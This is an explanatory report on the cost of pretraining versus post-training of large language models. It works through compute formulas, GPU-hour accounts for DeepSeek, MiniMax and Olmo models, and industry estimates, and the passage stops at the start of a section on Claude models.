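# Pretraining and post-training costs, and which of them keeps others from replicating frontier AI models

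## What are pretraining and post-training, and how is their cost counted?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train one in two stages. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. The result is a base model. Post-training is all the training after that. It turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, a reasoner that works through a problem at length, or an agent that uses software tools. Some developers publish their models' parameters, and anyone can download, run and further train these open-weight models. Whether this lets a newcomer get close to the frontier (the best current models) depends a good deal on which stage costs more.

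A familiar argument about open weights goes like this:

1. Pretraining is the costly stage of making a frontier model.
2. Post-training is cheap by comparison.
3. So whoever publishes a strong base model gives away the hard part.

In early 2025 there was good evidence that post-training was cheap. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just turned its base model V3 into a reasoning model called R1. That January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that produces reasoning, and that several companies could therefore build such a model if they started from a strong pretrained one. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, also found that laboratories were spending little on reinforcement learning compared with pretraining. But Amodei expected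 this to be temporary, because companies were already working to raise that spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. By November 2026, the researcher Nathan Lambert was comparing post-training to pretraining at the start of 2023, and he warned in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026) that its resource requirements were rapidly putting the complete frontier version out of reach. The claim that post-training is cheap may therefore be out of date, and checking it requires knowing what the stages are and how to count their cost.

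### The stages in order

A base model contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. O'Reilly Radar, a technology publisher's website, gives the example of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. If a user asked why people like golden retrievers, the model might reply with similar questions about labradors and poodles, because web pages full of questions are common. Pretraining has one clear target, which is to lower the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Developers run thousands of smaller experiments to choose the data and settings, then commit to a final run that can take over a month on thousands of GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic.

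Towards the end of pretraining, developers usually change the mixture of text, a step known as mid-training. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes training a model on 22 trillion tokens of general text, then 4 trillion with more code and about 5% synthetic reasoning data, then 1 trillion with more long documents. The last stage was meant to increase the amount of text the model can handle at once from 32,000 tokens to 256,000. The task is still next-token prediction, so these last 5 trillion tokens belong with pretraining. The boundary isn't firm, though, and counting them as post-training instead would move almost a fifth of the tokens into that category.

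Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of the desired answers. The arithmetic per token is the same as in pretraining, but there are far fewer tokens. Xiaomi used millions of examples with answers written by its own specialised models.

Preference training comes next, for qualities such as tone and helpfulness that no program can check. Developers collect pairs of answers along with judgments of which is better. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, and then adjust the main model so that its answers score well. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, the training maximises

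expected reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the number β sets how strongly the method holds the model near its starting point. Without that penalty the model can drift into answers that please the reward model and nobody else. Simpler methods, such as direct preference optimization, train on the pairs without a separate reward model.

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards replaces the judgments with a test, such as whether the answer matches or the code passes. Each task comes in an environment, which supplies the tools and the scoring method, and one complete attempt at a task is called a rollout. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) explains the most common open method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same problem several times, usually 8 or 16. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's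 score, then makes the behaviour in above-average attempts more likely and the behaviour in below-average attempts less likely. If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, all the differences are zero, and the developer has paid for rollouts that don't improve the model. This is one reason why choosing tasks of the right difficulty takes skill.

Distillation, finally, trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) distinguishes an offline form, in which the student imitates text the teacher has already written, from an on-policy form, in which the student writes and the teacher grades every token. In the on-policy version that Xiaomi used, the signal for each token the student writes is

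log (teacher's probability of that token ÷ student's probability of it)

The teacher's score for a token is positive if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student did, and negative if it assigns a lower one. A maths problem with a checkable answer gives one score for a whole attempt, which may run to thousands of tokens, while a teacher scores every token. That makes distillation an efficient way to pass on an ability, but somebody must first have paid to train the teacher.

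### How the recipes changed

In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for early post-training. According to Lambert, it had three steps: supervised fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples, training a reward model on 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts. Together, these steps were a small expense compared with pretraining.

The next two years brought more rounds of training and much more data, but not much more reinforcement learning. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the sequence. Meta's Llama 2 (2023) went through repeated rounds of preference training, with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Llama 3 (2024) went through six rounds, but its reward model was used only to filter answers, and there was no reinforcement learning on fresh attempts. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe from November 2024, used about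 a million fine-tuning examples and a million preference pairs, and ended with reinforcement learning on only about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers.

DeepSeek-R1 came out two months after Tülu 3 and turned these proportions around. DeepSeek first ran reinforcement learning directly on the base model, with no fine-tuning, and used the resulting model to write reasoning examples. The recipe for R1 itself then had four steps:

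1. Fine-tune the base model on more than 100,000 filtered reasoning examples.
2. Run reinforcement learning on reasoning problems until the scores stop improving.
3. Use the result to generate about 800,000 samples, three quarters of them reasoning, and fine-tune on those.
4. Run reinforcement learning again on a mixture of checkable problems and general preferences.

Most of the effort now went into the model's own attempts, while fine-tuning started the process and tidied up what reinforcement learning had found. One researcher told Scientific American, in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, that R1 might have influenced almost all the 2025 work on reinforcement learning in language models.

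In the 2026 recipes, developers train separate specialists for areas such as mathematics, coding and web search, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then combine them in one student model by on-policy distillation. Xiaomi's report was the first to describe the full procedure. DeepSeek had trained six specialists for V3.2 in December 2025 but still finished with one mixed round of reinforcement learning. For its next model, it replaced that round with distillation from more than ten teachers, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Lambert and Timbers give two main reasons for the change: training on mathematics, code and agent tasks in a single run eventually improves some abilities at the expense of others, and separate teams can build specialists in parallel. Developers could instead average the specialists' parameters, which takes almost no compute, but *Branch and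 Consolidate* reports that this is less reliable for large language models and uses it only to prepare the student for distillation.

Xiaomi's own scores suggest that the combining works, with exceptions. The student scored higher than the best available teacher on eight of twelve benchmarks. It scored 45.4 on a difficult web-browsing test, below the teacher's 51.7, and it was worse at creative writing than before the distillation.

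Not every developer works this way. For MAI-Thinking-1, from June 2026, Microsoft combined three specialists by fine-tuning on their reasoning traces and then ran more reinforcement learning, which is closer to R1's method. But when a developer trains ten specialists, post-training includes ten reinforcement learning runs, plus a distillation run in which every teacher has to be available to grade the student. An outsider copying this method has to pay for all of that or find the teachers somewhere else.

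### Counting the operations

The usual unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. For pretraining there is a simple rule:

pretraining FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Wolfe's *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* explains that the six in the formula is the sum of two parts. The forward pass, in which the model predicts a token, takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, takes about four. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on any one token, so the formula should count only their active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active.

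Reinforcement learning adds the cost of producing the text in the first place. Generating a token needs only forward passes, and training on it needs both:

reinforcement learning FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens generated + 6 × parameters × tokens trained on

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same compute formula as pretraining. On-policy distillation resembles reinforcement learning but adds a forward pass in which the teacher model scores the text. If the teacher is the same size as the student, distillation takes about 10 operations per parameter per token, compared with 8 for reinforcement learning.

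For example, a developer might have a model with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining, like DeepSeek-V3, and train it once on every token it generates.

| Training | Tokens | FLOP | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 100% |
| 1 million rollouts of 10,000 tokens | 10 billion | 3.0 × 10²¹ | 0.1% |
| 10 million rollouts of 1 million tokens | 10 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 90% |

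Both reinforcement learning rows use the same base model and method. One has ten times as many rollouts, each a hundred times as long, which raises post-training compute from a negligible fraction of pretraining compute to nearly the same amount.

R1 fell in between. An early outside estimate by Ege Erdil, which the research group Epoch AI later used as a baseline, put its reasoning training at about 2 trillion generated tokens and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a fifth of V3's pretraining. The formula above gives the same number of operations for that many tokens. (DeepSeek later published a lower cost than Erdil had guessed.)

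The bottom row of the table is plausible by 2026 standards. Lambert's slides include a Microsoft chart covering a million rollouts from one day of a production run, a rate that would reach ten million in ten days. The median mathematics or science rollout took 7 minutes, and the median software engineering rollout took 93 minutes and 249 turns. The chart doesn't show token counts, but Lambert infers that tasks of an hour or more probably use millions of tokens each.

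The formulas leave out several things, and most of these omissions make reinforcement learning look cheaper than it is. One omission is attention, the part of the calculation that relates each token to earlier ones. Attention takes more computation per token as the text gets longer, and DeepSeek's V4 report describes it as the dominant bottleneck at extreme lengths. The million-token row is therefore probably too low for a model without special measures to reduce that computation. The formulas also leave out the other models that grade the answers, and the ordinary computers that run the code and websites an agent practises on.

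Discarded rollouts also add to the compute. Chen and colleagues trained an open-weight Alibaba model with 235 billion parameters on coding tasks. To avoid waiting for the slowest rollouts, they started more than they needed and discarded 60% of those they started. At that rate, a developer has to start 2.5 rollouts for each one kept. If the discarded rollouts all ran to full length, generation would take 5 operations per parameter for each token trained on, instead of 2. Ten million kept rollouts of a million tokens each would then take about a quarter more compute than all of pretraining.

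### From operations to dollars

Nobody pays for FLOP directly. Developers pay for GPU-hours, one chip for one hour, and Epoch AI converts between the two with a formula that comes to this:

GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that training achieves. In a separate analysis of V3, Epoch AI assumed chips with a peak of 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and calculated a utilisation of about 23% from the run's 55-day length. At that rate, 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP take about 2.6 million GPU-hours, which would cost $5.3 million at an illustrative $2 an hour. This is close to the roughly $6 million DeepSeek reported, but it does not independently confirm that figure, because the utilisation was calculated from the run itself.

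Reinforcement learning usually uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. In pretraining the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once. Reinforcement learning requires the model to generate text one token at a time, and the chip spends much of its time fetching parameters and stored context from memory while doing little arithmetic. Xiaomi reports that generation is the dominant bottleneck of reinforcement learning for this reason. Chen and colleagues used 192 GPUs to generate rollouts and 64 to train on them, but the training GPUs were still idle 30% of the time and reached only 10.5% utilisation. In a second run, on tasks that turned out to be too easy, the training GPUs were idle 74% of the time. The European Commission (2025) assumes 50% utilisation in the worked examples of its guidelines on the EU's AI Act. The same number of operations takes almost five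 times as many GPU-hours at 10.5% utilisation as at 50%.

Comparing pretraining and post-training in FLOP understates the relative cost of post-training. Suppose that generation performs a fifth as many useful operations per GPU-hour as pretraining, and that the training part of reinforcement learning performs as many as pretraining. The ten million long rollouts then need about 4.8 million GPU-hours, or $9.5 million, which is 1.8 times the cost of pretraining, even though they use only 90% as many FLOP. The million short rollouts cost about $9,500. The factor of five is an assumption, and good engineering can shrink it, but generation would have to run almost as efficiently as pretraining for the two measures to agree.

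For small models, pretraining still costs far more than post-training. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein et al., 2026) estimates unit prices for a model with 4 billion parameters: $0.000000082 for a pretraining token, $0.0002 for a fine-tuning example and $0.0005 for a reinforcement learning prompt. At those prices, pretraining on 160 billion tokens costs about $13,000, while 100,000 fine-tuning examples cost $20 and 100,000 reinforcement learning prompts cost $50. People who know post-training mainly from academic experiments of this kind will find it hard to see how it could be the more expensive stage.

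A further confusion has nothing to do with formulas. When people quote "the cost" of a model they may mean any of three things:

- The final training run, which covers the compute that went into the released model and no more. The $6 million for V3 is a figure of this kind.
- The company's research compute, which also includes experiments, failed runs, data generation and models that never came out. Amodei set the $6 million against press reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek owned 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips worth around $1 billion.
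- The training that an outsider adds to downloaded weights. The outsider pays nothing for pretraining, and the whole bill is fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and whatever experiments it takes to get them right.

The European Commission tells developers to count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including samples they later discarded, but lets them leave out failed experiments that only added to the researchers' knowledge. The total therefore includes some of the compute wasted in a final run but omits most research compute.

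The outsider's cost is the most directly relevant to the argument about open weights. In the worked example, it is $9,500 or $9.5 million for the same base model, excluding experiments, depending on how many rollouts the outsider needs and how long they must be.

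## What did each stage cost in models with published accounts?

Few developers publish what each stage of training cost. The most useful accounts come from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and MiniMax and from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit that releases its Olmo models with their data and code. These accounts cover the training of particular models, so they leave out salaries and most experiments. In all of them pretraining cost more than post-training, by a factor ranging from about three to more than 500. Much of this variation comes from differences in how the developers count costs.

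The comparison here uses one ratio throughout:

post-training ratio = post-training GPU-hours ÷ pretraining GPU-hours

A figure of 100% would mean that the two stages cost the same. Pretraining again includes mid-training and the stages that lengthen the text a model can handle.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2,664,000 GPU-hours for the main pretraining run, 119,000 for extending the context and 5,000 for post-training. The chips were H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which puts the total at $5.576 million, including $10,000 for post-training. Post-training took about 0.2% as many GPU-hours as the other two stages combined, equivalent to about two and a half hours on the 2,048 chips used for pretraining.

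V3's post-training cost so little partly because DeepSeek distilled V3's reasoning ability from a model in the then-unreleased R1 series. The 5,000 hours can't include training that model, since R1 took far longer than that to train.

DeepSeek disclosed R1's cost later in 2025, when a peer-reviewed version of the paper appeared in Nature. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) breaks 147,000 H800 hours into three items:

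- 101,000 hours for R1-Zero, the model that DeepSeek made by running reinforcement learning directly on V3's base. This took 512 chips about 198 hours.
- 5,000 hours for creating the fine-tuning data.
- 41,000 hours for R1 itself, or about 80 hours on the same 512 chips.

At $2 an hour this comes to $294,000, or 5.3% of the cost of V3's pretraining. Scientific American pointed out that this was in addition to the roughly $6 million spent on the base model. More than two thirds of the $294,000 went on R1-Zero, which was not the model DeepSeek meant people to use. The three items don't include DeepSeek's trials of the method on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, which used older A100 chips.

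If V3's teacher cost as much as the released R1, including that cost would raise V3's ratio from 0.2% to 5.5%. The two models' costs are hard to separate in any case, because DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base and then used an R1-series model to teach the finished V3.

Ege Erdil's early estimate that R1's training generated 2 trillion tokens is very likely too high, given R1's published settings. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts per step, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. DeepSeek capped each attempt at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and at 65,536 tokens after that. Even if every attempt had reached its cap, R1-Zero would have generated only about 210 billion tokens, roughly a tenth of Erdil's estimate. R1's own run used less than half as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero's, so it is very unlikely to have generated the rest.

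The same numbers give a rough idea of how efficiently reinforcement learning used the chips. By the formula of 8 operations per parameter per token, 210 billion tokens take about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or 1.9% of V3's pretraining compute. But R1-Zero used 3.6% as many GPU-hours as pretraining did. Each hour of reinforcement learning therefore performed at most about half as many of these operations as an hour of pretraining, and probably fewer, because many attempts must have stopped short of the cap. (The formula ignores attention, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller.)

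### Models that start from an older checkpoint

In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek named low spending on post-training as one of three reasons why open models were falling behind closed ones on hard tasks. It gave V3.2's own post-training budget as more than 10% of the cost of pretraining.

It is less clear what the 10% is a percentage of. DeepSeek started V3.2 from a checkpoint of an earlier model, V3.1-Terminus, and trained it on another 946 billion tokens, mainly to adapt it to a form of attention that needs less compute. If "pretraining cost" means only this extra training, then at V3's rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens the baseline is about 170,000 GPU-hours, and 10% of that is 17,000, less than half of what R1's final run took. So low a figure is hard to believe, because each of V3.2's six specialists had its own large-scale reinforcement learning and the final mixed round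 ran for thousands of steps. DeepSeek also built more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for the agent tasks alone.

The more natural baseline is the whole pretraining of the V3 family. Ten percent of V3's published figure is about 278,000 GPU-hours, or $557,000 at $2 an hour, nearly twice R1's cost. The true number could be higher, because DeepSeek gave only a lower bound and the base had received more training since V3.

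DeepSeek's reported ratio of post-training to pretraining cost rose more than fiftyfold in a year, from 0.2% for V3 to over 10% for V3.2. Including the cost of V3's teacher raises V3's ratio to 5.5%, so the ratio only about doubled if V3.2's is a little over 10%. The increase could be larger, since nobody outside DeepSeek knows how far above 10% the budget went.

MiniMax's figure raises a similar problem with the starting point. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the full reinforcement learning run for its reasoning model M1 took three weeks on 512 H800s and cost $534,700 in rent. That is about 258,000 GPU-hours, so MiniMax must have assumed a price slightly above $2 per GPU-hour. The run produced both released versions of the model. The version that can write up to 40,000 tokens is an intermediate stage of the one that can write up to 80,000.

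The $534,700 covers only part of the work that turned MiniMax's earlier model, MiniMax-Text-01, into M1. MiniMax first continued pretraining on 7.5 trillion tokens, specifically to prepare the model for reinforcement learning, and raised the share of science, code, books and reasoning material to 70%. M1 uses 45.9 billion parameters on each token, so the extra pretraining took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If MiniMax used its chips as efficiently as DeepSeek did for V3, that is about 1.7 million GPU-hours, or $3.3 million.

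On this estimate, the reinforcement learning cost about 15% as much as the continued pretraining. It cost a smaller percentage of all M1's pretraining, since MiniMax had already paid to train the original model. Supervised fine-tuning would add something to the post-training cost. An outsider who downloaded MiniMax-Text-01 and repeated what MiniMax did would spend about $3.9 million, seven times the published figure of half a million dollars.

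M1's run also shows that the same number of GPU-hours can produce different amounts of training. MiniMax used about 1.8 times as many H800 hours as DeepSeek had on R1 and R1-Zero together. Because of its attention method, M1 needs only about a quarter as many operations as R1 to generate 100,000 tokens. In a test on a smaller open model, MiniMax's training algorithm also matched a rival method in half as many steps. MiniMax therefore probably did considerably more reinforcement learning per GPU-hour than DeepSeek, at least on long attempts.

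### Olmo 3, day by day

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account, covering a family of models whose largest version has 32 billion parameters. It reports elapsed days, numbers of chips, the settings tried and some of what went wrong, whereas DeepSeek gave a total for each stage. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, on a cluster of 1,024 H100s. The paper estimates the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per H100 per hour.

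Pretraining took about 47 of the 56 days:

- 9.5 days on 512 chips and then 35 days on 1,024, for 5.5 trillion tokens of general text.
- About 1.5 days for mid-training, as two parallel runs on 512 chips each, after which the team merged the two models.
- About one day on 1,024 chips to extend the context.

Counting only the chips in use, this comes to about 1.04 million GPU-hours. The $2.75 million figure is about $230,000 higher than the cost of the work itself because it includes the cost of all 1,024 chips from the first day, when pretraining was using only half of them.

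Pretraining also had problems. At the team's measured speed of 1,960 tokens per second per chip, 5.5 trillion tokens should take about 780,000 GPU-hours, but the main run took 977,000. Crashes, restarts and other engineering problems account for the gap, which equals eight days on the full cluster, nearly as long as all of post-training.

Post-training took about nine days. The team ran pretraining once, with settings chosen in advance, but ran each post-training stage several times. They say they had to find good settings for each base model by experiment because the theory of post-training, and of reinforcement learning in particular, is less developed.

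For supervised fine-tuning they tried four values of the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the parameters. Each run used 256 chips for 36 hours, and the four together filled the cluster. One run took 9,216 GPU-hours, or about $18,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, so all four took 36,864 GPU-hours, or about $74,000. Evaluating and merging the results took another 12 hours. Evaluation is a larger part of the work at this stage than in pretraining, partly because a reasoning model writes long answers to every test question.

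Direct preference optimization came next, using 64 chips per job. A full sweep of learning rates needed about 18 hours, but cluster instability stretched the work over several days. The final reinforcement learning runs took about five days, including at least one lost to further instability.

Post-training took 9 days and pretraining took 47, a ratio of 19%. Calendar time is the right measure for a developer who rents a fixed cluster and pays for it whether or not every chip is busy. The ratio in GPU-hours is less certain because several of the post-training jobs used only part of the cluster. The fine-tuning sweep alone used 3.6% as many GPU-hours as pretraining, and the ratio would be 21% if all 1,024 chips had worked for all nine days. A reasonable guess is about 8%, assuming that the first reinforcement learning runs used 224 chips, as a later one did, and that preference training involved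 about four jobs.

After releasing Olmo 3, the team continued their best reinforcement learning run for 21 more days on 224 GPUs, which produced Olmo 3.1 Think. The extension used about 113,000 GPU-hours, or $226,000 at the same price, three times as much as the fine-tuning sweep. The 56 days and $2.75 million don't include it. Adding it raises post-training to between 14% and 32% of pretraining, or about 19% on the same assumptions as before.

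Post-training's share for a 32-billion-parameter model from a non-profit rose from perhaps 8% to perhaps 19% because its developers let one reinforcement learning run continue for three more weeks, without changing the base model. A developer pays for pretraining once per base model, but can continue reinforcement learning for as long as the scores keep rising and the money lasts.

### Reports from 2026

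DeepSeek published less about the cost of its next model. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the pretraining setup and post-training methods, including model sizes, token counts and many settings, but gives no GPU-hours or dollars for either stage. We can still calculate the pretraining compute with the usual formula. The larger version, V4-Pro, uses 49 billion parameters per token and trained on 33 trillion tokens, so it took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3. The smaller V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than V3. On H800s at V3's efficiency, V4-Pro would have needed about 7.9 million GPU-hours, or $16 million at $2 an hour, though V4 may have run on other chips at a different efficiency.

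V4's post-training compute can't be calculated in a similar way without knowing how many tokens the specialists and the final student generated. Post-training would reach 10% of V4-Pro's pretraining compute only if these models together generated and trained on about 2.5 trillion tokens. With more than ten teachers, that is a couple of hundred billion tokens per model, about as many as R1-Zero could have produced at its caps. That many tokens is plausible but far from certain.

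The engineering suggests a large operation. DeepSeek built a platform on which one cluster manages hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once. A sandbox is an isolated environment where a model can run code and use tools safely. Even a complete count of GPU-hours would leave out the ordinary computers that run these sandboxes.

Secondary accounts of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, report how many sandboxes its reinforcement learning used, but that count is not enough to estimate the cost. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, with 104 billion active per token. Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that the model's reinforcement learning on agent tasks ran in 51 million sandboxes. If each sandbox hosted one attempt, Moonshot trained on all of them, and attempts averaged 10,000 tokens, the total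 would be about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, an eighth of V3's pretraining compute. If attempts averaged a million tokens, the total would be a hundred times larger, more than four times V4-Pro's pretraining compute.

### How far the ratios can be compared

Moving the boundary between the stages changes the ratios considerably. Counting context extension as post-training would raise V3's ratio from 0.2% to 4.7%. For Olmo 3 Think, counting both mid-training and context extension as post-training would raise the range from 4–21% to 10–29%. There is a case for this because the team deliberately put instructions and reasoning traces into the mid-training data to prepare the model for post-training, much as MiniMax did with its 7.5 trillion tokens. The definition used here counts all of this as pretraining, so it probably understates how much of the compute went toward making the models reason.

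The developers also differ in what they count. The Olmo figures include sweeps, evaluations and days lost to crashes. DeepSeek's figure for V3 covers only the official training and excludes earlier research and trial runs. If Olmo 3's post-training consisted of one fine-tuning run, one preference job and five days of reinforcement learning on 224 chips, the ratio would be about 3.6%, less than half the 8% estimate. Olmo's ratio is higher than R1's, but this is weak evidence that the Allen Institute put relatively more into post-training, because it may just have kept fuller accounts.

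The ratio of post-training to pretraining also depends on how much compute pretraining used. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) repeats figures from Meta's model card, which puts pretraining alone at 5.0 million H100 hours for Llama 4 Scout and 2.38 million for Llama 4 Maverick. If Meta had given Scout as many hours of post-training as DeepSeek gave R1, the ratio would have been 2.9%, compared with 5.3% for R1. A company that pretrains more efficiently, or just pretrains less, will appear to care more about post-training.

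Rental prices affect the totals more than the ratios between stages. DeepSeek and the Olmo team both assumed $2 an hour, and MiniMax's price was close to that. A newcomer renting from a large cloud provider might pay much more. *Spotlight* (2026), a paper on running reinforcement learning for image generators on spare cloud capacity, lists H100 prices collected from Amazon, Google and Microsoft in June 2026. The average was $10.08 an hour on demand and $2.87 for spot instances, which are cheaper because the provider can take them back at short notice. Olmo 3's 56 days would cost $13.9 million at the on-demand price and $3.9 million at the spot price.

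If a developer pays the same price per GPU-hour for both stages, the price cancels out of the ratio. But post-training can use GPUs rented at the cheaper spot price, which the provider can reclaim at any time. Reinforcement learning consists largely of separate attempts, and a developer can make them resumable after an interruption. DeepSeek did this for V4 by saving each token as the model generated it. Pretraining is disrupted more by losing chips because it uses thousands of them together in one calculation. If a developer paid the on-demand price for pretraining and the spot price for all post-training, a 10% ratio of post-training to pretraining GPU-hours would become less than 3% in dollars.

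None of these corrections makes post-training cost more than pretraining for any model in the table, as long as next-token prediction training counts as pretraining. The published or implied post-training costs of DeepSeek's and MiniMax's reasoning models are fairly close together, from about $300,000 to a little under $600,000, although V3.2's figure is only a minimum. A well-funded start-up with a suitable base model could therefore have afforded runs of this size in 2025, if it already knew what to run. The accounts support the old view that post-training was cheap, but they describe models that finished training by the end of 2025, and the ratios were already rising.

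The table lists GPU-hours on H800s for DeepSeek and MiniMax and on H100s for Olmo. Costs are based on $2 per GPU-hour, except for MiniMax's own figure.

| Model | Pretraining, GPU-hours | Post-training, GPU-hours | Post-training cost | Ratio | Main omission or uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 million | 5,000 | $10,000 | 0.2% | Training of the R1-series teacher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.78 million (V3's base) | 147,000 | $294,000 | 5.3% | Trials on a smaller model |
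| MiniMax-M1 | 1.7 million (estimate, continued pretraining only) | 258,000 (reinforcement learning only) | $534,700 | About 15% or less | Pretraining of the original base; fine-tuning |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.78 million (assumed to be V3's) | Over 278,000 (implied) | Over $557,000 | Over 10% | Which pretraining the 10% refers to |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 1.04 million | 37,000 to 221,000 | $74,000 to $442,000 | 4–21% | Chips used in the first reinforcement learning runs |
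| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 1.04 million | 150,000 to 334,000 | $300,000 to $668,000 | 14–32% | Same as for Olmo 3 Think |

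## How large is post-training's share at the leading companies now?

According to an outside estimate by SemiAnalysis, post-training and the experiments behind it now probably take more than half of all computing at Anthropic and OpenAI, and several times as much as pretraining. This estimate covers all the chips the two companies use. Neither company publishes how the compute for training a single model is split between pretraining and post-training. The best clue is a December 2026 statement by Anthropic about the total compute of its models. Under plausible guesses about model size, pretraining would still take more compute than post-training within a single model.

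### From a small expense to "pretraining scale"

Companies had a lot of room to spend more on reinforcement learning in January 2025, when Amodei wrote that all of them were spending little on it. R1's post-training cost 5.3% as much as its pretraining. A developer starting from that ratio could multiply post-training spending by ten and raise the total bill by only about 45%. The next tenfold increase would be much harder to afford, because post-training would then cost more than five times as much as pretraining.

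By July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI reported an increase larger than the first of those. At the launch of its model Grok 4, it said it had run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on its cluster of 200,000 GPUs. If that means equal compute, the ratio was about 100%, or 19 times R1's. But xAI did not give GPU-hours for the two stages, and "scale" could also refer to the number of chips. The statement is still good evidence that reinforcement learning was no longer a small expense at xAI.

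OpenAI was also shifting toward post-training, but with more difficulty. Epoch AI argues that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI chose to scale up post-training, where extra compute brought better returns. In Epoch AI's account, OpenAI could not yet do that much post-training on a base as heavily pretrained as GPT-4.5's, because it lacked the time and the compute for experiments. Epoch AI also thinks that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

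Lambert (2026) writes in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* that post-training went from a fairly lightweight process to the main way frontier models improve in 18 months.

### SemiAnalysis's estimate for Anthropic and OpenAI

SemiAnalysis has estimated how Anthropic and OpenAI together divided their compute in each quarter from the start of 2024 to the end of 2026. The later quarters are projections. Lambert reproduces its chart in his slides. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the first two.

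| Use of compute | First quarter of 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2026 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 67% | 7% |
| Post-training, including reinforcement learning | 5% | 55% |
| Everything else | 28% | 38% |
| Post-training ÷ pretraining | 0.07 | 7.9 |

The ratio in the last row rises about a hundredfold in under three years. The percentages are shares of all the computing the two companies do, so the ratio does not describe a typical model.

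"Everything else" is probably mostly inference, which means running finished models for customers. The AI Corner, a newsletter, quotes SemiAnalysis's Dylan Patel asking whether a very profitable laboratory would still give 40% of its compute to inference, and 40% is close to the 38% in the table. If inference fills that row, it leaves hardly any room for research experiments, so SemiAnalysis must be counting them under the training stage they support. The 55% would then include trial runs and abandoned methods as well as the reinforcement learning that went into released models.

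Pretraining's share can fall even while the companies spend more on it. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year. Even if both companies had grown at that lower rate, their combined spending would have increased about twentyfold between the two columns. Pretraining spending would have roughly doubled, while post-training spending would have grown more than two hundredfold.

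Reusing a base model also raises the company-wide ratio of post-training to pretraining spending. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months improved its models through post-training alone. Suppose a company pretrains one base model and makes four models from it, each with post-training that costs half as much as the pretraining. The company then spends twice as much on post-training as on pretraining in total, even though pretraining is the larger expense for each model considered separately.

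The last quarter of 2026 may also be unrepresentative, since a large pretraining run occupies a cluster for weeks or months and then stops. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. If the run would otherwise have started in December, the delay lowers pretraining's share for the quarter without making pretraining cheaper. Pretraining's share could also rise again at OpenAI, which SemiAnalysis says has fixed the problems that were holding back its pretraining.

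None of this casts doubt on the general shift toward post-training. Even if the true figures for late 2026 were 20% pretraining and 40% post-training, post-training would take twice as much compute as pretraining, compared with less than a tenth as much in early 2024. The exact factor of eight is much less certain.

### Claude models under 10²⁶ FLOP

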